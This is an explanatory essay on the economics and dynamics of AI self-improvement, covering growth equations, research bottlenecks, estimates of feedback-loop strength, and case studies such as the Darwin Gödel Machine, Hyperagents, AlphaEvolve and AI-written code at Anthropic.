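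Some properties depend on the frame, but others may not. In physics, a train's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but whether two trains collide is the same in every frame. So even if Abel and colleagues are right about agents, some facts about self-improvement may still hold in every frame.

### Where the links are weak

The economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon offered a much less arbitrary way to choose a system's boundaries. He began *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) by warning that an analogy between systems is helpful or misleading depending on whether the similarities it captures are "significant or superficial". According to the post *Simon on complexity* (2013), he was also skeptical of the idea, common in the era of cybernetics, that wholes can't be explained through their parts.

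Herbert Simon's main idea was *near-decomposability*. Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity* explains that interactions within each part of a complex system are usually stronger than interactions between parts, so in the short run each part behaves almost independently. One can therefore find the boundaries between parts by looking for where interaction is weak.

Simon's parable of two watchmakers helps explain why such parts are common. Tempus has to start a watch over whenever someone interrupts him, but Hora builds small assemblies that hold together by themselves. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus would finish a watch of 1,000 parts about once in 23,000 attempts, while Hora would finish an assembly of ten parts about nine times in ten. Simon thought evolution works in a similar way, so the complex things that have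 had time to appear are those built from stable parts.

This supports Good's defenders to some extent. The neurons in a researcher's brain exchange signals constantly, while her notebook affects her only when she reads it. Her AI model passes a great many numbers between its layers for every word it writes, but it receives only a few words from her. Two observers who measured these exchanges would probably draw the same boundaries, even if they had different interests. Those boundaries need not match the skin or a computer's casing. *Handout for discussion I-501* (Dunivin, 2017), which covers Simon's paper, includes Simon's point that closeness in space may not give the most useful description of a hierarchy, so two computers on different continents could form one part if they exchanged enough data.

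But near-decomposability means only that the parts are almost independent in the short run. The explosion argument concerns many rounds in which each improvement feeds the next, and a link that hardly matters at first could matter a great deal later. To find out which boundaries matter, one has to track the weak links over time.

### Minds and tools in two equations

The following example is invented, and its numbers don't describe any real economy. Let B be the quality of people's minds and T the quality of their tools, both starting at 1, and suppose they change according to these equations:

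dB/dt = bT

dT/dt = cB + dT

The term cB is what minds contribute to improving tools, dT is what tools contribute to improving tools, and bT is what tools contribute to improving minds. Let c be 0.04 and d be 0.02 a year.

If b is 0, the equations describe Yudkowsky's view of history, in which the mind is a protected level. B stays at 1, and T follows the curve 3e^(0.02t) − 2. T's growth rate starts at 6 percent a year, falls to 2.2 percent after a century, and then approaches 2 percent. Tools help to make better tools, as lathes do, but they don't improve the minds.

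If b is above 0, minds and tools both end up growing at a common rate g. In that case gB = bT and gT = cB + dT. Putting the first equation into the second gives g² = dg + bc, which has the solution

g = (d + √(d² + 4bc)) / 2

With b at 0.03, the square root is about 0.072 and g is about 0.046, or 4.6 percent a year.

Suppose a critic agrees with Clark and Chalmers that tools can be parts of a mind, and counts half of the tools as part of it. The extended mind is then M = B + T/2, and the remaining tools are R = T/2. With b at 0, the same equations become dM/dt = 0.02M and dR/dt = 0.02M. The extended mind now grows by exactly 2 percent a year, so it looks like something that has always improved itself. Redrawing the boundary hides the protected level but doesn't remove it, because M − R still equals B, a *conserved quantity* that stays at 1 however large M and R become.

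The new boundary doesn't change the growth rate of the whole system either. With b at 0.03, the equations become dM/dt = 0.02M + 0.06R and dR/dt = 0.02M. They give the same equation for g as before, g² = 0.02g + 0.0012, so growth again settles at 4.6 percent. The growth rate of "the mind" does depend on the frame, as Abel and colleagues would expect. With b at 0, it is zero for the brain and 2 percent for the extended mind. But everyone who tracks both variables will agree on the system's long-run growth rate and on whether anything in it is conserved.

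The same is true of units. If someone measures tools in units twice as large, T halves, so b has to double and c has to halve to describe the same process. Neither b nor c means much alone, because the growth rate depends on their product bc, which is the strength of the whole loop from minds to tools and back. But if b is zero in one set of units, it's zero in all of them.

### What a single total hides

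A historian might record only the total of minds and tools, B + T. With b at 0, the total grows by 3 percent a year at first and by 2.01 percent a year after 200 years. By then minds make up less than 1 percent of the total, and their constancy has almost no effect on the figures. The historian concludes, correctly, that the system as a whole has been improving itself at a steady rate for a long time.

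Suppose that b then rises to 0.03 because people find a way to turn better tools into better minds. Extending the old trend for 50 years predicts a total 2.7 times as large, but the equations give one about 10.5 times as large, because growth jumps to almost 5 percent and then settles toward 4.6 percent. The historian was right about the past, but couldn't tell from the total that one part of the system had never changed, or what would happen when it did.

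Chollet and Vinding run the same risk when they treat civilization as one improving system. Other simplified descriptions can also mislead. Gershenson and Heylighen argue in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?* that the same system can appear to organize or disorganize itself depending on how finely an observer describes it.

However, the example supports Yudkowsky's argument less than he wants. If b stayed at 0 and d rose from 0.02 to 0.046, growth would also settle at 4.6 percent. The trend can therefore break without any change in minds, if tools become much better at making tools. If growth did speed up, the historian couldn't tell from the total alone which of the two links had changed.

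### Finding a link that seems not to be there

In practice, b may be small but not zero, and someone would have to look for it. Ashby gave an example in *Design for a Brain*. The zoologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan raised some ducklings that bathed every morning in a tin of water. One morning he gave them the tin empty, and for about ten minutes they went through the motions of washing in it. The empty tin seemed to have no effect on them. But the next day they soon gave up, and on the third day they walked up to the tin and left. Ashby pointed out that many laboratory experiments on animals deliberately cut such links, and warned against concluding that they don't exist outside the laboratory.

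The duckling example is a reason to be cautious about claiming that the human brain has stayed the same throughout history. The commenter Pearson thought that learning rewires the brain more deeply than Yudkowsky allowed, and better food and schooling may have had effects that are easy to miss over a single lifetime. But the effects of a small link stay small for a long time. The table gives the long-run growth rate for several values of b, with c and d as before.

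| Link from tools to minds (b) | Long-run growth a year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 35 years |
| 0.001 | 2.2% | 32 years |
| 0.03 | 4.6% | 15 years |
| 0.3 | 12% | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 36% | 1.9 years |

With b at 0.001, tools are about 8 percent better after a century than they would be with no link, and more than five times better after a thousand years. This fits Simon's point about weak interactions. Yudkowsky can therefore admit exceptions such as writing and science without giving up his main point, because a nearly protected level behaves almost like a protected one over the periods people usually care about. Raising b from 0.001 to 0.3 would be only a difference of degree, but a very important one.

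Ashby's way of combining the two cases is better than either side's. He observed that one can treat a system without feedback as one with feedback "at zero degree", but can't treat a system with feedback as if it had none, because feedback gives it properties it wouldn't otherwise have. So a critic may describe an unchanging brain with improving tools and an AI that redesigns itself as two cases of the same kind of system, but it doesn't follow that they will behave alike.

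Whether a loop runs through a component is thus a fact about the process, and it doesn't depend on whether we call the component a tool or part of the mind. We can test for a loop as Yudkowsky suggested testing for recursion, by adding something at one point and watching whether the effect comes back to it. If b is 0, adding better tools speeds up toolmaking but never improves the brain. If b is above 0, it also improves the brain, which then makes better tools.

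### Faster growth without an explosion

In this example, closing the loop speeds up growth but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely, however strong the link is. In the table, b rises a hundredfold from 0.03 to 3, but growth becomes only about eight times as fast, because when b is large the growth rate rises roughly with the square root of b. For any fixed values of b, c and d, the percentage growth rate settles at a constant, so each doubling eventually takes as long as the last, and the system never becomes infinite in a finite time. Doubling every 1.9 years would still transform society within a decade, and many people would call that an explosion.

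Closing the loop does change the kind of growth in one case, when d is 0 and tools don't help to make tools. If b is also 0, T rises linearly, by 0.04 a year. If b is 0.03, growth becomes exponential and settles at about 3.5 percent a year. If scientific progress has been linear, as Chollet says, a new link of this kind could make it exponential without making it explosive.

The result depends on the form of the equations. Here the contributions of minds and tools are added, so doubling both only doubles the rate at which they improve. In the earlier example, brains and knowledge were multiplied, so doubling both made knowledge grow four times as fast, and each doubling took less time than the last. The loop ran through the brain in both examples, so a closed loop isn't enough to predict an explosion. The prediction also requires knowing how much faster the system improves when all the parts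 that feed the loop have doubled.

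## Which inputs the improvement loop can reproduce

Growth economists have a standard equation for how fast a system improves as its inputs grow. It contains an amount of research effort, a level of technology and a few constants that people can try to estimate from data, but no term for minds or tools. Charles Jones published the usual version in 1995. Several researchers have since applied it to AI, including Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

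### The growth equation

The equation is:

dA/dt = k·L^m·A^p

A is the level of technology. In work on AI it usually means algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when reaching the same performance takes half as much computing power. L is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and k sets the units. The exponent m measures how much extra researchers help. If m is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If m is 0.75, they make about 1.7 times as much, because they sometimes duplicate one another's work. The exponent p measures how existing technology affects further progress. If p is below 1, doubling technology less than doubles the speed at which it advances, so the same researchers achieve a smaller percentage gain every year. Economists describe this as ideas getting harder to find.

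If L stays constant, technology grows roughly as t^(1/(1−p)). When p is 0.5, that is the square of the time elapsed, so the percentage growth rate keeps falling toward zero.

Suppose instead that the number of researchers, L, grows steadily. The percentage growth rate of technology, A, is k·L^m / A^(1−p), which stays constant only if L^m and A^(1−p) grow at the same rate. That happens when A grows m/(1−p) times as fast as L. The ratio m/(1−p) is the *returns parameter*, r, the number of times research output doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

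The loop closes when L is proportional to A, so that doubling technology also doubles research effort. The equation becomes dA/dt = k·A^(m+p), and growth accelerates only if m + p > 1, which is equivalent to m > 1 − p, or r > 1. The table shows two cases, both with m = 0.75.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| m + p | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| r | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 16% shorter | 19% longer |
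| If the first doubling takes a year | Infinitely many doublings fit into 6.3 years | The tenth doubling takes 4.8 years |

With p at 0, closing the loop still helps a great deal, since technology grows as the fourth power of time when it would otherwise have grown in a straight line. But it doesn't explode. (In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), r stands for m + p, so its values differ from those here, although both versions cross 1 at the same point.)

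Both results hold wherever we draw the boundary of a mind. If a searchable notebook makes a researcher twice as productive, it doubles L whether or not we count it as part of her. In this framework, a protected level is any input that doesn't grow when output grows.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, similarly restated the dispute as a question about the returns on reinvesting better thinking. He described three scenarios. In a "fizzle", an AI that spends an amount of work w on improving itself gains only the logarithm of w. If w is 1,000, the gain is about 6.9, and reinvesting that gain adds less than 0.01 more. In a "combustion", which he roughly attributed to Hanson, AI joins a world economy that keeps growing exponentially, but at a faster rate. In an "explosion", an AI reinvests its gains in larger and faster brains. He also proposed that each side write down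 its curve of returns, so that historical evidence could refute some of them.

### When the loop ran through people

For most of history, people supplied the research effort, and better technology increased the population. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* summarizes work by the economist Michael Kremer (1993), who found that population and economic growth rates both rose substantially over the past million years. Growth was roughly proportional to the population at the time. In the simplest model of this process, m and p are both 1 and population is proportional to technology. Then dA/dt = k·A², and each doubling of A takes half as long as the one before.

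A loop of this kind accelerates, which is a problem for Chollet, who describes civilization's progress as linear. It is also a problem for Yudkowsky, who thinks history stayed slow because nobody could redesign the brain. The loop could accelerate without a redesign because the number of brains could grow, and a fixed brain design limits the process much less if people can make more copies of it.

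The loop worked only while better technology led to larger families. As incomes rose, birth rates in one country after another stopped rising with income and began to fall, which is why population has not followed the curve that forecasters in 1960 extended to infinity. Technology kept advancing, partly because countries put a larger share of their people to work on research, but that share can't rise above 100 percent.

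### Researchers that a company can copy

AI could allow the improvement loop to reproduce researchers. It takes more than twenty years to raise and train a human researcher, but a company can start another copy of a model whenever it has chips free. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought suggests that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI today. A company whose AI systems matched those researchers could run thousands or millions of copies.

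Better technology would also increase the number of copies. If an AI can do research as well as a person, and someone finds a way to run it with half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Research effort is the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so with the chips fixed, L is proportional to A. This is the closed loop in the equation, and it accelerates if r is above 1.

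In this model, the number of AI workers explodes, but none is more intelligent than the first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the model as something like a lower bound, because the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent. Yudkowsky would expect that to matter more, since he thinks better minds are worth far more than extra ones. But if the simple model is right, an explosion can happen without the AIs becoming more intelligent.

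### Inputs that stay scarce

The simple model leaves out that AI researchers need computers to test their ideas as well as to think. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 percent of its research computing power for the final training of models and 90 percent for experiments. A million extra researchers with no extra chips might spend most of their time waiting for computing power.

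Economists measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, which describes how easily one input can replace another. At 0 the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. Suppose researchers L and computing power C matter equally and the elasticity is 0.5. Effective research R is then:

R = 2 / (1/L + 1/C)

If L and C both start at 1, so does R. If the number of researchers then rises a thousandfold while computing power stays at 1, R rises to 2/1.001, so research less than doubles. The table shows how much this result depends on the elasticity.

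| Elasticity of substitution | Research from 10 times the researchers | Research from 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |

Any elasticity below 1 limits what extra researchers can achieve, although the limit can be high. At an elasticity of 0.8, the limit is 16 times the starting level.

Growth can also accelerate for a while before a bottleneck stops the acceleration. Suppose r is 1.5 and the elasticity is 0.5, but researchers are scarce at first, with L at 0.25 and C at 1. One percent more researchers then adds 0.8 percent to effective research, so the loop's strength is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, and growth accelerates. Once L has doubled to 0.5, one percent more researchers adds only 0.67 percent, so the strength falls to 1 and the acceleration ends. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They expect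 them because AI will probably improve some parts of model training much more than others. If training has two necessary stages that cost the same, making one of them free only doubles overall efficiency.

Yudkowsky's guesses imply a much milder bottleneck. In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, he guesses at a fiftyfold speedup from researchers who think a thousand times as fast but use ordinary computers, and so have to run smaller, shorter experiments. He guesses that ordinary researchers with processors a thousand times as fast would speed up progress "by at most a factor of 5". With equal weights, a fiftyfold gain needs an elasticity of about 1.1, which is just high enough that there is no ceiling. With an elasticity of 0.5, the same gain would require giving researchers about 98 percent of the weight, so computing power would hardly matter.

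Spending data suggest a figure between these. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the share it spends on an input equals the percentage gain in output from one percent more of that input. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If that share stayed the same however many researchers there were, a thousand times as many would do about ten times as much research. That is a large gain, but a fifth of what Yudkowsky guessed. The comparison is rough because his researchers are faster rather than more numerous, so they avoid having to coordinate a huge staff.

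Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power well. Whitfill and Wu tried in 2025, using changes in the relative cost of the two, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could give research teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare the results. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

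Computing power may limit the use of good algorithms as well as the search for them. Gundlach and others (2025) found that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case where an algorithm helps only if the developer has enough computing power to exploit it. A company with a fixed amount of computing power would then gain nothing from better algorithms beyond a certain point, however many its AIs invented.

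Data are another input the loop may be unable to produce. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can write large numbers of math problems, keep the ones whose answers check out, and train the next model on them. This works because checking an answer is easier than finding it, which isn't true in every field. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate *narrow* capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter to the wider economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones improved at an ordinary pace, so an AI might become vastly better at optimizing code without becoming much better at running a hospital.

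### Loops through chips and money

If computing power is the bottleneck, an intelligence explosion needs a loop that produces more of it. In 2025, researchers at Forethought distinguished three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms while the chips stay the same. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more of them. Each later loop can increase something the previous one held fixed.

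The argument for the production loop is largely economic. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* gives the example of a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run and does the work of a human knowledge worker, which could bring in $20 or even $200 an hour. Profits that large would attract trillions of dollars to chip production, and the new chips' earnings would pay for more chips.

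In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of the software loop and the economic loops add up, and growth accelerates if the total is above 1. As an invented example, a software loop with a strength of 0.6 would die out by itself but accelerate if joined by an economic loop with a strength of 0.5. The economic loop can run through a whole country's output or through one company's revenue. At present it runs partly through investors' hopes, because the laboratories pay for most of their spending with outside investment.

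The economic loops are slower than the software loop and depend on other people's cooperation. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 data center projects in America in the first three months of 2026. A single company would also find it harder to keep the gains than with the software loop, because suppliers, power companies and customers would share them.

### How long each round takes

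The equation treats improvement as continuous, but real loops come in rounds. Each model must be designed, trained and put to work before it can help with the next one. The time for one round is the *generation time*, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth can't become infinite in finite time unless the generation time shrinks toward zero.

Suppose technology, A, starts at 1 and grows according to dA/dt = A², with time measured in years. In continuous time it becomes infinite after one year. If instead each round of improvement takes a year and adds A² at the end, technology goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, but it remains finite after any finite number of years. If each round took half as long as the last, as it did for Yudkowsky's engineers running on their own chips, adding one unit per round would be enough to make technology infinite in a finite time.

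Yudkowsky makes the same point about speed by comparing AI to Fermi's reactor. The chain reaction took two minutes to double because it depended on the roughly 0.6 percent of neutrons that were released late, by the products of split atoms. If the other neutrons alone had given the same multiplication factor, k, Yudkowsky notes, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Likewise, he expects an AI's intelligence to explode only if it can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories.

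A round of improvement can take seconds when an AI rewrites the software tools around it, months for a large training run, and could take decades for the machines that print the most advanced chips. The fastest loops change only a small part of the whole system, so they probably run out of improvements soon. This suggests that growth in an intelligence explosion would speed up as machines took over from people, settle into a much faster exponential once the rounds could get no shorter, and finally level off. Even without any acceleration, a steady tenfold speedup would produce a decade of progress each year.

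### Estimates of the loop's strength

In 2020, Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors published well-known evidence on research productivity, comparing growth in a field with the research effort behind it. Thorstad reports that, by their figures, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold from 1971 to 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. The industry kept up this pace by spending far more on research.

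This fall implies a high value of r, though people often cite it as evidence against an explosion. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times over those years while research effort doubled only about four times, which gives an r of about 5. If better chips had produced proportionately more chip designers, this loop would have been strong enough to explode. It didn't because the designers were people, and better chips don't produce more people. This r is based on transistor counts, though, and a chip with twice as many transistors needn't support twice as much research.

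For AI, Cunningham and colleagues estimate r in the same way. By one estimate, the computing power needed for a given level of performance falls to a third each year. Laboratory staff have been growing two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so research effort has also roughly tripled each year. That puts r at about 1, the threshold, but only if research effort is proportional to algorithmic efficiency.

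They therefore add two more links. The first runs from algorithms to capability, which they measure with an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many tests. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The second runs from capability to research effort, and almost nobody has measured it. When r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, which is an increase of about 15 percent per point.

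Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual productivity gain is 9 percent for each point the models improve. Anthropic's models gained 16 points in a little over a year, and its engineers reported in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely exaggerated, and they conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but is getting stronger.

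This conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The table uses other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list and keeps their assumption that research effort triples each year.

| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | r | Would 9 percent per point sustain the loop? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (main training stage, small models) | 0.4 | No |
| 2.5 times (main training stage, largest models) | 0.8 | No |
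| 3 times (main training stage) | 1.0 | No |
| 3.5 times (all stages) | 1.1 | No |
| 10 times (all stages) | 2.1 | Yes |

The highest figure leads to the opposite conclusion. The comparison may be unfair, though, because research effort has probably grown faster than threefold in recent months, which would bring r back down. The average of 9 percent could also conceal a rise in the gain per point. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, it would have averaged about 19 percent per point, well above the threshold.

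Ramez Naam, who used Intel to argue against an explosion in 2010, is more skeptical. His September 2026 article, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would need to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, put their own gain from AI at between 1.4 and 2 times. With that range in place of the fourfold figure, Cunningham and colleagues' method implies a similar result, that the loop must become about 3.5 to 7 times stronger. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far to trust people's reports of their own productivity. Naam adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

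Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that two other economists, Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, similarly found that each unit of AI progress takes more resources than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. METR, however, studied Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of a recent acceleration there. Both could be right, because AI can speed up research a great deal while r stays too low to make the speedup self-reinforcing.

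### Thorstad's doubts

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that machine intelligence will explode, most of them about whether fast growth can last. He thinks ideas become harder to find because of the nature of problems, so replacing human researchers with machines won't help. He argues that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

That is true, but a closed loop can add researchers faster than their productivity falls. In the exploding case from the first table, with m at 0.75 and p at 0.5, a thousandfold improvement in technology cuts the growth achieved per researcher about 178-fold. But there are then a thousand times as many researchers, so growth is 5.6 times as fast as at the start. Declining productivity would stop the explosion only if it were steep enough to push r below 1, and the eighteenfold fall in chip research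 was not that steep. The decline might be steep enough in medicine, where the number of new drugs approved in America per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s.

His argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work can become instant but the rest can't speed up at all, the algorithm can become only ten times as fast. Defenders can reply that a clever system would work on the remaining tenth, as the loops through chips would do in the elasticity example. But the system would have to do this for every input, and the slowest input would then limit overall progress.

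Thorstad also points to physical limits, such as transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. Yudkowsky answers such arguments by saying that a supernova isn't infinitely hot either, but nobody could survive one in a fireproof suit. This is a good reply if the limits are far away. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns might not prevent progress "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond the present, and no one knows how much further the limits are.

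An objection is that intelligence grows slowly even when computing power grows quickly. Exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. One reply is that whether the gains look slow depends on the scale used to measure them. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, chess ratings are logarithmic, so when a program's rating rises linearly, its odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially.

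The index that Cunningham and colleagues use behaves as Thorstad describes, rising by the same number of points each time computing power doubles. A loop can still accelerate if every point multiplies research effort by a large enough factor. Almost nobody has measured whether a point does this. Thorstad's objection therefore identifies the weakest part of the evidence, but it doesn't defeat the argument.

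Thorstad's argument rests on his view that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Chips have probably had an r above 1, so that alone isn't extraordinary. It would be extraordinary for r to stay above 1 while capability grows by many orders of magnitude, and no measurement made today can establish that it will. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the same limitation applies to skeptics, because slow growth over one range can give way to faster growth over the next. Thorstad is right that defenders who claim an explosion is likely bear the burden of proof. In his own example, world population growth sped up for a very long time, and the growth rate alone couldn't have been used to predict that people would choose to have fewer children.

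## Where improvement feeds back in AI development today

Estimates of r treat a whole company or industry as one quantity, so they can't show which parts are improving. Individual projects can show this, because the people who build a self-improving program know exactly what it can change. The useful questions about each project are what the program changes, what stays fixed, and whether the gain makes the next improvement easier to find.

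The programs discussed here are all built around a large language model, whose behavior depends on its *weights*, the billions of numbers learned during training. Developers add ordinary software, often called *scaffolding*, that gives the model instructions, passes it files and runs the code it writes. A model with enough scaffolding to carry out tasks by itself is called an *agent*.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

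The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite any part of itself as soon as it had proved that the change would help. Nobody can prove such things about practical software, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with an experiment. The program starts with one coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive of earlier ones. That agent reviews the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive.

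After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 percent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports, up from 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The score was higher, at 38 percent, on the 50 exercises that had guided the search, so some of the gain on those was luck or overfitting. The changes were practical, such as viewing a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

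The weights of the model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed frozen throughout, as did the tests and the rule for picking the next agent to modify. To find out whether the gains fed back, Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every change. That version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, while the agents that modified themselves kept getting better. So a better agent was also better at producing agents. This is the kind of feedback Yudkowsky had in mind when he asked whether extra output changes a process's rate. The experiment doesn't show that the rate kept rising, and nobody knows whether the agents would have continued to improve in a longer run.

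How much a better model helped depended on the agent's code. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent, whose scaffolding was deliberately minimal, solved 19 percent of the SWE-bench tasks, no better than before. The rewritten agent solved 59.5 percent, almost ten points more than with the older model. But the program couldn't change the model itself, and models went on to improve a great deal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to nearly the maximum score in two years, using scaffolding that people helped to design. An agent that could change only its own code would have missed most of that improvement.

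The history of the run also bears on Thorstad's point that intelligence and skill at design are different abilities. Two modifications on the way to the best agent lowered the score, and the later gains came from descendants of those weaker versions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by measuring how productive an agent's whole line of descent is. So even in coding, an agent's own score is an imperfect guide to how well it will make improvements.

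### Making the improvement procedure editable

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't rewrite one of its steps, a hand-written procedure that turns test results into an instruction about what to change next. The design also relies on the assumption that whatever makes an agent better at its task makes it better at modifying itself. That is plausible for coding, but an agent that got better at writing poetry wouldn't become better at editing its own code.

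*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed the fixed step. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that solves problems and a meta agent that modifies the whole program, including itself. Letting the meta agent edit itself avoids the limit of a fixed improver, at least in the code, whereas adding a second fixed program to improve the first would only have moved that limit up a level.

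Hyperagents matched the earlier system on coding and did better on other tasks, including predicting whether conferences had accepted or rejected AI papers and writing the reward functions that train a simulated robot. The score on paper decisions rose from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a human-designed reviewer. The starting score of 0 is misleading because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format, and part of the early progress came from fixing that. The earlier system also did fairly well on both tasks after people rewrote its fixed step for them, and the difference between that version and the hyperagents wasn't statistically significant.

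The most informative experiment separates the improver from what it improves. Zhang and colleagues tested hyperagents that had evolved on paper decisions and robots on an unfamiliar task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent, so it could change the task agent but not itself, and ran 50 rounds. The table gives the gain in the median score over five runs.

| What came from the earlier runs | Gain after 50 rounds |
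|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The evolved task agent only | 0.10 |
| The evolved meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent, so the earlier runs had produced something better at improving agents in general. This is one of the most direct measurements of an improved optimizer so far. However, the features the evolved meta agents had acquired look a lot like record-keeping tools. The agents had written themselves a log that compares the scores of successive versions, and a memory of notes on what had worked and what to combine next. Zhang and colleagues credit features like these for the gain, but they base this on reading the code, not on removing the features one at a time.

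The case therefore resembles the researcher who moves to a searchable notebook. The model never changed, and an observer who identifies the thinker with the model would say that a fixed thinker had made better tools for itself. Those tools raised its ability to improve other agents from almost nothing to a good deal. Critics of Good's distinction can fairly cite this case, since the better tools made the optimizer better.

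The hyperagent results aren't an example of an explosion. After 200 rounds in which they could keep modifying themselves, hyperagents with evolved parts reached 0.64 and those that started from nothing reached 0.61, a difference that could be chance. Most of the advantage of the evolved parts seems to have been a head start. A grader designed by people scored 0.67, and a hyperagent that started from that grader reached 0.70. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

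The model, the set of tasks, the scoring and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing which agent to modify also stayed fixed. There is still a protected level, but it now consists of the model and the tests rather than the agent's own instructions.

### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses Google's Gemini models to propose changes to a piece of code, scores the results automatically, and keeps the best versions as starting points for further changes. It doesn't rewrite itself, but some of the code it has improved is used to produce Gemini. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve found a faster way to split up large matrix multiplications, which sped up one heavily used routine by 23 percent and cut Gemini's training time by 1 percent.

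This is a closed but weak loop, because Gemini models found the change and later Gemini models benefit from it, but the benefit is small. Making one routine 23 percent faster shortened the whole training job by only 1 percent, so the routine must have taken up about a twentieth of the time, and even an instantaneous version would have saved only about 5 percent. If every new generation of Gemini found another 1 percent saving, it would take 69 generations to halve the training time.

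The other reported gains feed back into AI development by different routes. According to Google Cloud, a better way of assigning jobs to machines recovers on average 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide, some of which can go to research. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* reports that the chip designers checked the change before it went into a coming design, so this gain can't feed back until the chips are manufactured.

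The largest gain may be in people's time. Google DeepMind says that improving such a routine used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. If so, engineers can attempt several routines in the time that one used to take, and many small savings could add up to well over 1 percent. Google supplied all these figures, and it has reason to choose impressive ones.

Unlike Yudkowsky's compiler, AlphaEvolve needn't stop after a single gain, because people can give it a new routine to work on whenever the old one stops improving. At least in the published cases, people have to choose these targets, so they are part of the loop.

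### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

Anthropic's figures describe how far Claude, its family of models, takes part in building the next Claude across the whole laboratory. According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and not their value. It also thinks the fourfold speedup its staff reported in March was somewhat too high.

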